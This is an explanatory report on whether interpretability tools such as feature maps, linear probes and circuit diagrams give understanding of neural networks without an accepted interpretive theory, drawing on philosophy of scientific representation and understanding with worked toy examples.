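# Do interpretability representations yield understanding without an accepted interpretive theory?

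## What are feature maps, probes and circuit diagrams, and what is in dispute about them?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of additions and multiplications. Its designers choose the layout of the calculation and a training procedure, which sets the numbers used in the calculation. There are often billions of these numbers, and nobody writes down what they are for. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what happens between input and output. In this report, an *interpretability representation* is any picture or instrument that researchers make to show what happens inside a network, such as a feature map, a probe or a circuit diagram.

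Researchers use these representations to predict what a network will do, sometimes successfully. But they have not agreed on what the parts of the representations stand for, or on what justifies one reading over another. This raises the question of whether a person can understand a network through a representation whose interpretation is still unsettled.

### Layers, activations and directions

A network consists of layers of units. For each input, every unit holds one number, its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies each activation in the previous layer by a weight and adds up the results. Many networks then apply a simple step, such as replacing negative sums with zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, writes the network as a chain of such transformations,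 each nested inside the next.

Suppose an invented layer has only three units, and their activations for the sentence "What a lovely film" are 2, 1 and 0. These form the vector *h* = (2, 1, 0), a point in a space with three axes called the activation space. (Real layers often have thousands of axes.) If a unit in the next layer has the weights (0.8, −0.6, 1), it receives 0.8 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 1.

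A direction in activation space is an arrow of length 1 from the origin, for instance *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The projection of *h* onto *u* measures how far the point lies along that arrow: 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 2. If "What a dreary film" gives the activations (0, 0, 3), its projection is 0, so the direction separates the two sentences. The first unit alone would also separate these two sentences, but a direction can pick up a pattern spread over several units. Researchers became interested in directions because single units often respond to several unrelated things, which they call polysemanticity. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore use the word "feature" for any geometric structure in activation space whose activation both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression.

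### The three kinds of representation

A feature map shows what a unit or a direction responds to. For a network that classifies images, it might be a sheet of the nine photographs that activate one unit most strongly, all containing a dog's snout, which someone has labeled "dog snout". For a language model, it might be a list of text passages with the most strongly activating words highlighted and a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". Researchers have used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that split activations into many separate directions, to find millions of directions for which such lists can be made. Engineers who build vision networks also use "feature map" in a narrower sense, for the grid of activations that one filter produces across an image. That grid is part of the network's own computation, whereas the annotated sheet is something researchers make to describe the network.

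A probe is a small classifier that researchers train, separately from the network, to read a chosen property from its activations. If each sentence is a dot in activation space, blue for favourable reviews and red for hostile ones, a linear probe draws a line between the two clouds. In the three-unit layer, the direction *u* with a threshold of 1 would work as a probe that classifies any projection above 1 as praise. A linear probe has the general form *ŷ* = *g*(*Wh* + *b*), where *W* and *b* are numbers fitted to labelled examples and *g* turns *Wh* + *b* into a prediction. High accuracy means that the probe can decode the property from the activations. A sufficiently flexible classifier can also fit noise, so careful studies add control tasks that train the same kind of probe on random labels.

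A circuit diagram is a graph whose nodes are selected parts of a network and whose arrows are connections between them. Its makers claim that these parts together carry out a particular task. The well-known induction head circuit has two main nodes. Both are attention heads, components of a transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) that move information from one position in a text to another. Suppose a text contains the name "Ada Lovelace" and, later, the word "Ada" again. The first head has attached to "Lovelace" the information that "Ada" came just before it. The second head matches the new "Ada" with that information and raises the probability of "Lovelace" as the next word. Attribution graphs, which trace one output back through many labelled features, are much larger than this circuit's diagram.

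### Correlation and intervention

A researcher can make a feature map or fit a probe without changing anything in the network. Both show correlations, meaning that certain activation patterns tend to occur when the input has a certain property. In an intervention, the researcher changes an internal state and observes the effect on the output. The three-unit layer is enough to show why a state's correlation with an input property need not match its effect on the output.

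Subtracting 2 × *u* from the vector (2, 1, 0) removes everything that lies along *u* and leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0). The probe's output is now 0, so it would classify the sentence as hostile. But the next unit, with weights (0.8, −0.6, 1), receives 0.64 + 0.36 + 0 = 1, exactly as before. If no other unit takes input from this layer, the network does not use the direction, however well the probe scores. If the next unit's weights were (1, 0, 0) instead, its input would drop from 2 to 0.8, so the direction would affect it.

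Deleting a component or its contribution in this way is called ablation. Researchers also use patching, which inserts an activation recorded from a different input, and steering, which adds a vector to push the output in one direction. Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that engages with a network's internals and supports its causal claims with interventions. They add two cautions that the toy layer is too small to show. An ablation that has no effect does not prove that the network ignores the deleted information, because a large network may hold it in several places. And showing that an intervention changes the behaviour is a much weaker result than identifying the mechanism behind it.

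### Two senses of "representation"

The word "representation" is used here for two different things. AI researchers use it for patterns of activation inside the network. Duede calls this the functional sense, in which a pattern counts as a representation because it affects behaviour or serves some goal. Philosophers of science usually use the word in a relational sense, in which a model stands for a target, as a street plan stands for a town.

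Internal representations and interpretability representations are most clearly distinguished by who uses them. Kieval (2026) points out in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that the network itself uses the states it learns, while a scientific representation has to suit human reasoners, with their limits. An *internal representation* is therefore a state inside the network that carries information and that the network uses. The vector (2, 1, 0) is a candidate. The scatter plot of blue and red dots is an interpretability representation, made for people, and it may misrepresent the vector.

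The word "feature" can cause the same confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that it sometimes refers to a component of the network, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes to a property of the input, such as a curve or positive sentiment. Philosophers call the component the vehicle and the property the content. Labeling a feature map "dog snout" assigns a content to a vehicle, and most of the dispute is about what justifies that assignment.

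### Understanding the network or understanding the world

Suppose a hospital trains a network to predict an illness from scans. A feature map of that network might help someone see why it classifies scans as it does, and it might also suggest something about the illness. Duede distinguishes these as model-directed and world-directed interpretation, and success at one does not guarantee success at the other. Kieval argues that probes and patching serve mainly the model-directed purpose. They can establish that a network uses information about some property of the world, but this does not give people a model they can use to reason about the world themselves. The discussion below is mainly about understanding the network. It considers the world where an argument about content depends on it, as an argument about the label "dog snout" must.

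### What an interpretive theory would contain

An *interpretive theory* is a set of claims about what the parts of an interpretability representation stand for and why researchers may read them that way. People who say that interpretability has or lacks such a theory often mean different things by it, so it helps to distinguish three levels.

The lowest level consists of rules for reading the figure, such as that a brighter highlight means a higher activation, that the nine photographs are the ones with the highest activations in a stated collection, and that an arrow means one node's output feeds another. Without these rules, a reader would see a feature map only as a sheet of photographs. The rules are mostly conventions that authors can state, and they are rarely disputed.

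The next level up is a theory of encoding, which concerns how networks store information. The best-known candidate is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions, so a projection like the one computed above measures how strongly a concept is present. It is usually paired with the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network encodes more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap slightly. Barez and colleagues describe such core hypotheses as not yet rigorously proven. They find decent support for a weak version of the linear hypothesis, on which some concepts have linear representations, and substantial evidence against the strong version, which covers all concepts. Even a full proof of the linear hypothesis would not show that humans can understand the features. The online essay *The strong feature hypothesis could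 be wrong* and the discussion under it point out that a network might use linear features that no human can make sense of, or intelligible features in a format more complicated than a direction.

The highest level is philosophical and concerns what makes a vector represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Williams and colleagues list several possible grounds, including the vector's relations to inputs, outputs, training examples or other vectors. Some theories of content start from the information a state carries, and others from a structural correspondence between the states and what they are about. This level also includes the questions of when a description explains anything and whether a network has a single correct decomposition into parts. Williams and colleagues doubt that it does, noting that in biology a mechanism at one level contains further mechanisms, and the level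 that matters depends on the investigator's aims.

Hardly anyone can work without any theory, because that would mean doing without all of this. Anyone who fits a linear probe already assumes that a linear reading is worth trying. It is much more common to work without an *accepted* theory, meaning one that the research community treats as common ground. One laboratory may use the linear hypothesis every day while another rejects it. The field is currently in this position. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the study of network mechanisms as still largely qualitative and more reliant on human judgement than on compact principles, and says that its core assumptions still need to be formalised.

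### The dispute

Both sides agree that interpretability representations sometimes predict well, but they disagree about what this success is worth without a shared interpretive theory. One side favours a *predictive reading*, in which researchers use a representation only to make predictions about the network and make no claim about what the representation's parts stand for. The other side holds that without an interpretive theory, nobody can say what has been understood or tell a real finding from an artefact.

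An experiment with parentheses is the best short case for the predictive reading. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data equally well: a string is true if it has as many opening as closing parentheses, or it is true only if the parentheses also nest properly. The string "())(" passes the first test and fails the second. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar kinds of string, but they differed on strings where the rules disagree. Using only familiar kinds of string, the researchers looked for attention heads whose attention reliably distinguished the places where nesting breaks down from the rest. Models with such heads usually applied the nesting rule to the unfamiliar strings. Ablation then showed that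 some of these heads worked against the nesting rule. Someone who assumed that these heads implement nesting would therefore have predicted the models' behavior correctly despite being wrong about what the heads do. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist, after the philosophical view that science should provide predictions and need not uncover hidden truths.

This is good evidence that a forecast can be right even when the causal explanation behind it is wrong, but not that one can forecast without any theory. The researchers knew which heads to look for only because they had an idea of what tracking nesting would look like. They could also check that idea against a whole population of models, which someone with one very large network cannot easily do.

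In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found that a standard analysis picked out brain regions that seemed to predict the emotions shown. They had run many tests without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar result for a language model with random weights. The untrained model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe on its activations predicted their sentiment with better than trivial accuracy. The probe succeeded even though the network had not learned to represent sentiment, presumably because even a random calculation preserves traces of the input words. Comparing a trained network with a randomised one catches many such errors, but it does not help when several incompatible explanations fit the trained network equally well. The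 paper describes this as the deeper problem.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sides with the pragmatists and values explanations as models that support prediction and control. The dispute is therefore less about whether prediction matters than about what must accompany it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026), also pragmatist, warns that undisciplined pragmatism can excuse vagueness, because researchers may claim success on easy stand-in tasks and avoid the harder question of whether their findings generalise.

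Those who want more theory can point to cases where theory changed the experiments. Researchers in early probing studies claimed to extract a language model's "beliefs" from its activations. The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes generalised poorly, and that a state which carries information counts as a belief only if the system uses it. According to Williams and colleagues, later researchers responded with new datasets and with interventions to test for such use. A defender of the predictive reading can reply that poor generalisation is a failure of prediction, which researchers could discover and fix without agreeing on what a belief is.

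## Can a scientific picture represent anything before its parts are interpreted?

On a predictive reading, researchers use a probe or a circuit diagram without claiming anything about what its parts stand for. It is fair to ask whether the probe or diagram is then a representation or only a useful device. Philosophers of science have long asked the same about maps, scale models and equations. They call the use of such things *surrogative inference*, which means drawing a conclusion about one thing by reasoning about another that represents it. For example, a shipbuilder drags a wooden model hull through a tank to find out how powerful an engine the real ship needs.

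Accounts of what justifies these inferences fall into two families. On *substantive* accounts, the inferences are sound because some relation, such as similarity or denotation, connects the model with its target. On *deflationary* accounts, there is no such relation, and calling something a representation only means that people may draw conclusions from it. The two families differ on whether representation or inference comes first, but they are closer than one might expect on the need for interpretation.

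### Denotation and the key

In 1997 the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes described modelling as three steps: denotation, demonstration and interpretation. One of his examples is a diagram of Galileo's. Distances down a vertical line stand for elapsed time, and horizontal lines stand for the speed at each moment (denotation). The horizontal lines fill a triangle, which has the same area as an equally tall rectangle half as wide (demonstration). In physical terms, this means that a body accelerating evenly from rest covers the same distance as one moving steadily at half the final speed in the same time (interpretation). The demonstration would still be valid if the lines stood for nothing, but it would only prove something about triangles.

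In *Scientific Representation*, Nguyen and Frigg (2022) set out four conditions for representation: denotation, exemplification, keying-up and imputation. They call the account DEKI, after the initials. Litmus paper, which they mention in passing, is simple enough to illustrate all four. Suppose a cook dips a strip into lemon juice and the strip turns red.

The strip *denotes* the juice because the cook uses it to find out about the juice. It *exemplifies* redness because it is red and she uses its redness, rather than its narrowness or dampness, to learn about the juice. A *key* pairs each color with a property the juice might have, red with acidic and blue with alkaline. The cook then *imputes* acidity to the juice. She may be wrong if the strip is old, but the strip would still represent the juice, only inaccurately.

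Interpretation enters this account at two places. The first is the model itself, which Nguyen and Frigg define as a pair *M* = (*X*, *I*), where *X* is an object and *I* an interpretation that matches its features with features of some domain. This step is trivial for litmus, since a colour is interpreted as a colour, but not for the hydraulic machine with which the economists Phillips and Newlyn modelled an economy. Someone had to decide that the flow of water stood for the flow of money and the level in one tank for a bank's reserves. Without that interpretation, the machine would not have been a model of an economy. The second place is the key *K*, which turns the exemplified features *Z*₁, …, *Z*ₘ into the features *Y*₁, …, *Y*ₗ that the user may impute. Redness does not resemble acidity, so without the key the cook cannot infer acidity from a red strip.

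A key can contain a good deal of science. Suppose a model ship is a hundredth of the length of the real one. The nineteenth-century engineer William Froude found that the two hulls make the same wave pattern only if the model moves at √(1/100), or one tenth, of the ship's speed. The resistance from making waves is then proportional to the water each hull displaces, which for hulls of the same shape is proportional to the cube of the length. The key must therefore multiply the model's wave resistance by 100³, or a million, so 0.1 newtons in the tank means 100,000 newtons at sea. Multiplying by 100, as one would for lengths, would give only 10 newtons.

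In their general account, Nguyen and Frigg leave the users of each model to specify its key. Feature maps need both sorts of key. One is the convention that a brighter highlight means a higher activation, which is like the colours on an underground map. The other, that a higher activation means more of the concept, is closer to Froude's rule because it could be false.

### Five entitlements

The best-known deflationary account is Mauricio Suárez's *inferentialism*, which holds that *A* represents *B* only if *A* directs competent users' attention to *B* and allows them to draw specific inferences about *B*. A sticker reading "Sample 4" on a glass of juice meets the first condition but fails the second, because nothing about the juice follows from the number. Suárez deliberately avoids claiming that the two conditions are sufficient, or that they explain why people call things representations.

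Critics have found this too vague. In *Scientific Representation*, Khalifa, Millson and Risjord (2022) try to say what the practice of drawing such inferences consists of. They list five entitlements that a scientific community has to secure before anyone may draw a conclusion about the target from a result about the model.

| Entitlement | What the community must be able to justify | The litmus strip |
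|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Conclusions from the model answer the question at hand | The cook wants to know whether the juice is acidic. Litmus could not tell her how much sugar it contains. |
| Characterization | The model's elements have an appropriate interpretation for this target | Red goes with "acidic", and chemists can defend this because the dye changes colour with acidity. |
| Measurement | Measuring the target has reliably supplied the model's values | She dipped a clean strip into this juice and looked at it in good light. |
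| Derivation | The result follows from the model, so interpreted and measured | The strip is red and red goes with "acidic", so the result is "acidic". |
| No defeaters | No further fact refutes the conclusion or undercuts the support for it | The juice contains no beetroot, which would have stained the strip anyway. |

Characterization can look like a formality here, so Khalifa and colleagues use a harder case, a pair of equations:

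d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy*

d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y*

The equations d*x*/d*t* = α*x* − β*xy* and d*y*/d*t* = δ*xy* − γ*y* make *x* and *y* rise and fall in turn, except at special values such as *x* = γ/δ and *y* = α/β, where both stay constant. We can't conclude anything about the world from this until we say what *x* and *y* stand for. Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra took *x* to be a population of prey and *y* a population of predators, with α as the prey's growth rate and β*xy* as the losses to predation. That interpretation needed a defence, because ecologists objected that α*x* lets the prey multiply without limit when nothing eats them, which no species does. Chemists use the same equations for reactions that use one another's products.

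When ecologists fitted predator-prey equations to the Hudson's Bay Company's records of lynx and rabbit pelts, the rabbit figures sometimes matched the predator equation better than the prey equation. They joked that, according to the model, the rabbits were eating the lynx. The joke depends on the characterization of the data, because two columns of numbers cannot be the wrong way round until someone has said which column is the rabbits. A forecaster who only wanted to continue the curves might never have noticed the reversal.

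If attaching the words "rabbit population" to *x* already makes *x* denote rabbits, then deflationists tacitly rely on denotation, the relation they wanted to do without. Khalifa and colleagues reply that characterization connects a model with language, and that talk of denotation merely endorses the inferences people are entitled to make. Sartori (2026) disagrees in *Smugglers of reference*, defending what his subtitle calls the inevitability of model denotation. Both sides require someone to interpret the model's elements first, so it matters little for the present question who is right.

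Millson and Risjord also argue that DEKI cannot distinguish the proper use of a map from what they call its fortuitous misuse. For example, a walker who mistakes a contour line for a footpath may follow it and still arrive at the inn. According to Khalifa, Lawler and Shech's introduction to *Scientific Understanding and Representation*, Frigg and Nguyen reply that an account of representation should settle which conclusions properly follow from the map, and that whether those conclusions are true is a separate question.

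In the parentheses experiment described earlier, a mistaken belief about the attention heads could also lead to a correct forecast by luck. A correlation across many models supported the forecast, and would have done so whatever anyone thought the heads were doing.

### Do neural networks represent the world?

Kieval applies both families of accounts to neural networks used in science. In the case of the hospital network that predicts an illness from scans, the network is now the model and the illness is the target.

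He begins with the substantive accounts, which require users to match parts of the model with features of the target. Scientists who apply a generic network, meaning a standard design with few built-in assumptions about the subject, usually don't do this. The main obstacle is that a weight in a deep network can be useful without corresponding to anything in the patient. The network passes its inputs through many layers of nonlinear steps, often with far more weights than the data have features. Size matters less, because a linear model with a million terms is also too large to survey, yet each of its coefficients has a meaning, namely how much the prediction shifts when one measured feature changes and everything else stays fixed. Since nobody has matched the network's parts with the illness, substantive accounts have to deny that the network represents it.

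The five entitlements give a more mixed result. Kieval grants that sensible choices of data and design can secure relevance and measurement, and that the network's calculation serves as the derivation. Characterization is missing. This leaves the *bare form* of surrogative inference: the model yields *P*, therefore *C* is true of the target. For example, the network's output is "ill", so the patient is ill. A conventional weather model supports conclusions of the same form, but a forecaster can also point to which of its variables stand for pressure and wind.

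This leaves Kieval with two options he dislikes. If surrogative inference requires characterization, many successful scientific tools do not represent anything. If it does not, as a generous reading of Suárez would allow, then any practice of drawing conclusions about one thing from another counts as surrogative inference, and the concept becomes nearly trivial.

Emily Sullivan defended a more favourable view in *Do Machine Learning Models Represent Their Targets?* (2023). As Kieval reports her argument, sceptics assume that a representation must resemble its target or share its structure, but highly idealized toy models show that it need not. The checkerboards used to study segregation, for example, do not look like any city. Kieval agrees that toy models and machine learning models are both idealized but thinks the comparison omits how their parts are interpreted. People who use the checkerboard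 can say that the pieces are households and the squares are homes, whereas people who use a generic network have no such list.

Duede, who is sometimes counted among the sceptics, also concludes that networks represent their targets as highly idealized models do. His reason is that people interpret the input and output layers. For example, the input numbers might stand for someone's height in centimetres and the output numbers for points scored per game. He sees no good evidence that individual units in the layers between stand for individual aspects of the target. He compares networks with a lattice gas, a model of a fluid that uses discrete time steps and a two-dimensional grid. The model reproduces the fluid's large-scale flow, but it would be a serious mistake to take the grid for the structure of water.

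Duede also examines why people believe that the hidden layers contain more. One reason is that each layer builds on the last, so edges might combine into shapes and shapes into objects. Duede compares this to a photograph of a painting of an orchard. The photograph preserves much of the painting's visual information, but it is a picture of the painting rather than the orchard. In the same way, each layer represents at most the layer before it. Heat maps are another reason. If the pixels that most influence the label "eagle" lie on the beak and the eyes, people may infer that the network has learned about beaks. But networks often rely on statistical shortcuts, such as the blurred backgrounds of wildlife photographs, and inactive units may matter as much as active ones. Duede was writing in early 2023, before most of the work with sparse autoencoders. The directions found since then are better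 candidates for representations than single units, but labeling a direction still assigns it a meaning, and Duede wants such assignments to be justified.

Kieval, Sullivan and Duede hardly disagree about the facts. People interpret these networks' inputs and outputs, but mostly not what lies between. The question is whether that is enough for a network to represent anything. Litmus is a reason to think it might be, since the cook interprets only the colour and knows nothing about the molecules in the dye. But chemists can explain why litmus turns red in acid, whereas often the only thing connecting the output "ill" with illness is the network's past accuracy.

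Kieval's own remedy, *indirect characterization*, would give some further reason to expect that a network has learned real structure, even though nobody can say what a particular weight means. It relies on design choices based on knowledge of the subject. For example, the designers of AlphaFold2, a network that predicts the folded shapes of proteins, made its estimated distances between amino acids conform to the triangle inequality, which says that the distance from *A* to *C* cannot exceed the distance from *A* to *B* plus that from *B* to *C*. Real distances obey this rule, so it steers the network away from impossible shapes.

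He admits that this is not a full characterization. At one point he holds that networks represent only if their design contains such knowledge, but at another he holds that a generic design gives weaker warrant for the same inferences. The second position would make the difference between representations and mere predictors a matter of degree.

### When the network is the target

Kieval thinks probes and patching do not help with this problem because they are used to study the network rather than the illness. But the network is the right target for someone who wants to understand it. It then replaces the illness as the thing being modeled, and the probe or circuit diagram becomes the model. Kieval does not pursue this case, but we can try applying his argument to it.

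Suppose engineers train a second deep network to read a language model's activations and predict whether the model's next answer will be wrong. Even if its predictions are excellent, this probe is itself a generic network whose middle layers nobody has interpreted, and any conclusion drawn from it has the bare form. Kieval's argument therefore applies to the probe unchanged.

In the linear probe described earlier, however, every number has a definite meaning. The 0.8 in *u*, for instance, is how much the second unit counts towards the verdict. Kieval contrasts this kind of model with deep networks, though the probe's features are activations. Measurement is easier than in most sciences, since a computer can copy every activation. In a circuit diagram, a node just as plainly stands for an attention head, and an arrow for a connection that anyone with access to the network can look up. Because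 people built the network, they had identified its parts before anyone drew a picture of them.

The relevance of this thin characterization depends on the researcher's question. If she only wants to know whether other favourable reviews will also score above 1, she needs the plain reading, a label for the probe's output and a fair sample of reviews. If she wants to know whether the network relies on sentiment in choosing its output, the direction *u* has to stand for something the network uses. In the first version of the toy example, removing everything along *u* did not change the next unit's input. This defeats the conclusion that the network relies on sentiment but does not affect the prediction about other reviews.

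Even if the input had changed, the researcher would still have to show that the direction represents sentiment and not, say, the presence of cheerful adjectives. Showing this requires some view of what gives an internal state its content. Kieval's objection therefore applies again when someone labels part of a network with words about films or dogs.

His remedy has a counterpart here. Researchers prefer linear probes partly because a simple classifier can learn less on its own, and partly because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks store concepts as directions. If the hypothesis is true, a linear probe's form suits its target, much as the triangle inequality suits proteins, and the probe's success is better evidence of what the network has stored. By Kieval's reasoning, that would count as indirect characterization. But nobody doubts that distances between amino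 acids obey the triangle inequality, whereas the linear hypothesis is still disputed, and a probe justified by it is open to the same doubts.

### Can any reading do without theory?

*The Immortal Science of ML* (Andrews, 2025) argues that nobody can do without theory. This would apply to a supporter of the predictive reading who stops at the thin characterization and claims to have used none. The essay is about machine learning in science generally, and it attacks what Andrews calls the *theory-free ideal*, the belief that science should minimize or even eliminate theoretical input. Andrews uses "theory" broadly, to include knowledge of the subject and any prior idea of what the phenomena are.

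The main argument is about induction, the step from observed cases to new ones. Counting several observations as cases of the same thing requires a concept of that thing, which the observations do not supply. Andrews finds a formal parallel in the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory, but notes that their philosophical meaning is disputed. The theorems show that if all possible learning environments are equally likely, no learning algorithm generalizes better than any other across all of them. An algorithm does well in a particular environment because its assumptions happen to suit that environment.

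Andrews compares AlphaFold2 with a popular way of plotting gene activity. AlphaFold2 succeeded with the help of a great deal of biological knowledge. For example, its inputs include alignments of related protein sequences, because amino acids that vary together across species are likely to touch in the folded protein. To plot gene activity, researchers measure thousands of genes in each cell, compress the measurements in two stages into a coloured two-dimensional plot, and interpret the clusters as meaningful groups of cells. Supporters praise this method for being driven by data and free of human bias. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they already knew. They could not recover the shape from the plot, and the plot contained groupings that were not in the original.

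Interpretability researchers make similar plots of activations. Anyone who treats the clusters in such a plot as the network's own categories assumes that the compression preserved the relevant distances. Researchers can run Chari and Pachter's check here too, by planting a known structure in artificial activations and seeing whether it survives the compression.

Even the modest probe for film reviews depends on such choices. Someone decided that being favourable was a property worth looking for, labelled the examples, picked a layer and assumed that new reviews would be like the old ones. All of that is theory in Andrews's sense, so no reading is free of it. But the sense is so broad that few defenders of prediction would object, and Andrews accepts that most working scientists do not expect to do without theory altogether. These choices do not amount to an interpretive theory, because they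 imply nothing about what the direction *u* stands for. A researcher can know what a favourable review is, and expect next month's reviews to resemble this month's, without any opinion about how networks encode sentiment. If next month's reviewers turn sarcastic, however, the probe's past accuracy is a poor guide, and whether she should keep trusting it depends on whether the direction tracks praise or only the vocabulary of praise.

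## Does understanding require a theory, or is reliable prediction enough?

A researcher whose probe consistently sorts film reviews correctly can predict something about a network. Whether she also understands the network depends on what understanding is. The philosopher Carl Hempel's view is the most favourable to her. In the 1960s he treated understanding as a subjective by-product of science. On his account, an explanation shows that an event was to be expected, given the circumstances and the laws. If she can already use the probe's track record to judge what to expect, then on this view she lacks only a feeling of comprehension.

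The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks replied by imagining a black box whose predictions always come true. They argued that it would not be a scientific theory, because nobody could grasp how it makes its predictions. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (Krenn, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) applies the point to chemistry. If a computer found the best possible battery material, chemists would not understand it unless they could use the underlying principles elsewhere without more computation.

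Anyone can predict exactly what a neural network will compute by running a copy of it. If perfect prediction were enough for understanding, copying the file would complete the work of interpretability. But the neuroscientists Peiran Gao and Surya Ganguli observed in 2015 that researchers lack a meaningful understanding of a trained network even though they know its every connection, its learning rule and its whole training history. So understanding a network must take more than predicting it.

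### Knowledge of an explanation, or skill with a theory

In *Distinctively Scientific Understanding*, Chakravartty distinguishes understanding a representational device by itself from understanding some part of the world as the device describes it. The first requires only competence with the device's language and mathematics, while the second requires an interpretation of how the device relates to the world. Anyone who can compute a projection understands the film-review probe by itself, but does not yet understand anything about how the network produces its output.

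Chakravartty also suggests that conflicting interpretations of the same device may both be rationally permissible. That is plausible for long-running disputes, such as whether to believe in unobservable entities or merely use theories about them. It is less plausible when researchers disagree about whether a network uses a certain direction, because an intervention can count heavily against one side.

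On the most demanding account, understanding why something happens means knowing a correct explanation of it. Kareem Khalifa, one of the philosophers who proposed the five entitlements, calls this the *received view*. Höhl, in *Scientific Understanding*, gives the example that she can know that she has blond hair by looking at it, but to understand why, she needs to know something more, for example about inheritance. Khalifa defends a refined version in which understanding improves as someone grasps more of the correct explanations and their connections, and as that grasp comes closer to scientific knowledge.

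A purely predictive reading fails this standard because a researcher who makes no claim about what the direction *u* stands for has no explanation to know. An explanation that predicts correctly by luck also fails. Someone who believed that all the attention heads in the parentheses experiment implement nesting would have made a correct forecast, but their explanation was false of some heads. For Khalifa, scientific knowledge also involves comparing an explanation with its plausible rivals, which is hard in a field that has not agreed on how to tell two readings apart. But a single laboratory that made this comparison successfully would understand its network even if nobody else accepted its theory.

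De Regt (2015) argues in *Scientific understanding* that understanding does not require truth. He reasons that scientists often gain understanding from unrealistic or even fictional models, so if understanding required truth, they would have very little of it. He takes understanding to be the skill of using a theory to predict how a system will behave. The theory must be *intelligible* to the people who use it. According to the criterion he and Dieks proposed, a theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic qualitative consequences without performing exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a swarm of molecules can see that heating a sealed tin will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often.

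The induction head circuit gives a similar kind of foresight. Someone who knows how its two heads work can expect, without running the network, that it will give "Quitch" a higher probability in a text containing the invented name "Blorn Quitch" and later the word "Blorn". A researcher can just as easily foresee that adding *u* to the activations will raise the film-review probe's score by 1. But the next unit in the toy network ignores that direction, so her intuition about the probe would mislead her about the network.

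De Regt therefore treats prediction as central to understanding but not enough for it, because the predictions have to come from a theory that people can reason with. The theory does not have to be true or generally accepted. One group of researchers could gain understanding from the linear representation hypothesis even if others reject it.

One objection is that this view counts too many cases as understanding. For over a thousand years, astronomers predicted the positions of planets with epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger ones. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* cites this as prediction without understanding. Yet a skilled astronomer could use epicycles to tell roughly when Mars would appear to move backwards. De Regt can accept that such an astronomer understood the planets in the context of his time, but Khalifa has to say that the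 astronomer did not understand why they moved as they did.

### Useful falsehoods and practical skill

Catherine Elgin accepts some falsehoods, which she calls *felicitous falsehoods*. These are idealisations that are "true enough" for a purpose and draw attention to what matters for it. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. In the air of a room, the molecules fill well under one per cent of the space, so the assumption hardly affects the calculated pressure. It becomes a serious error if someone compresses the air until the molecules nearly touch. Elgin still wants understanding to have a basis in fact and to respond to evidence, so usefulness alone does not make a falsehood felicitous.

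Suppose a unit labelled "dog snout" also responds to the snouts of bears. The label is true enough for sorting photographs of pets, but not for sorting photographs from a zoo. A researcher needs some idea of what else activates the unit to know where she can rely on the label. In the parentheses experiment, the belief that the heads implement nesting was good enough for forecasting, but would mislead someone who planned to delete one of the heads that worked against the rule. Elgin's account can therefore be used to defend an inaccurate interpretation within limits, but it gives less support to a purely predictive reading, which includes no interpretation to defend.

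*A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (Stuart, 2025) offers more support for the view that reliable prediction is enough. It says a person has *pragmatic understanding* of a system if she has the skills to manipulate it robustly and successfully for her goals, and deserves credit for gaining them. Unlike mere abilities, skills are things people learn and have some control over using. For example, anyone with good eyesight can see the grey patches on an X-ray, but finding the tumour is a skill that radiologists learn. Stuart even allows that chemists who believed in phlogiston, a substance supposedly released in burning, had pragmatic understanding of combustion because they could skilfully produce and measure it.

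By this standard, an engineer might come to understand a language model by steering it. After months of practice, she might know which vectors make its answers more formal and how strongly she can apply them before the text becomes incoherent, even if she has no settled view of what the vectors represent. Someone who only reads a score from a trained probe has much less pragmatic understanding, because she manipulates nothing and has practised little.

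The philosopher John Bengson objects that such understanding requires an intellectual grasp of the method as well as skill in using it. Stuart answers that people often master a method before anyone has described its steps, and cites a four-year study of ecologists who did so. That seems right about skill, but the engineer still cannot say why her vectors work. Stuart argues that explaining something also takes skill, since a person must be able to reason with an explanation and not merely repeat it, but it does not follow that every skill comes with an explanation.

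### Does better prediction cost understanding?

If people understand through models they can think with, a more accurate model might give them less understanding. Chirimuuta (2020) argues in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* that this has happened in parts of brain research. For nearly three decades, researchers decoded intended movements from the motor cortex with the *population vector algorithm*, which assigns each neuron a preferred direction and adds up these directions, weighted by the neurons' firing rates. If a "down" neuron fires 50 times a second and a "left" neuron 20 times, the predicted movement points about 22 degrees to the left of straight down. A person can estimate this direction without doing the trigonometry.

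The algorithm wrongly assumes that the preferred directions are evenly spread. Recurrent neural networks, whose activations feed back into later steps of the calculation, let users of a brain-controlled cursor reach targets faster than an improved linear method did. But their developers cannot say in advance how a change in firing would alter the predicted movement.

Chirimuuta finds the same development in research on vision. Older models, which add up the light falling on different parts of a neuron's field of view, predict responses to dots and bars fairly well but fail on natural scenes. A convolutional network, the type commonly used to recognise images, did much better, predicting responses to natural scenes fairly well even when trained only on responses to flickering noise.

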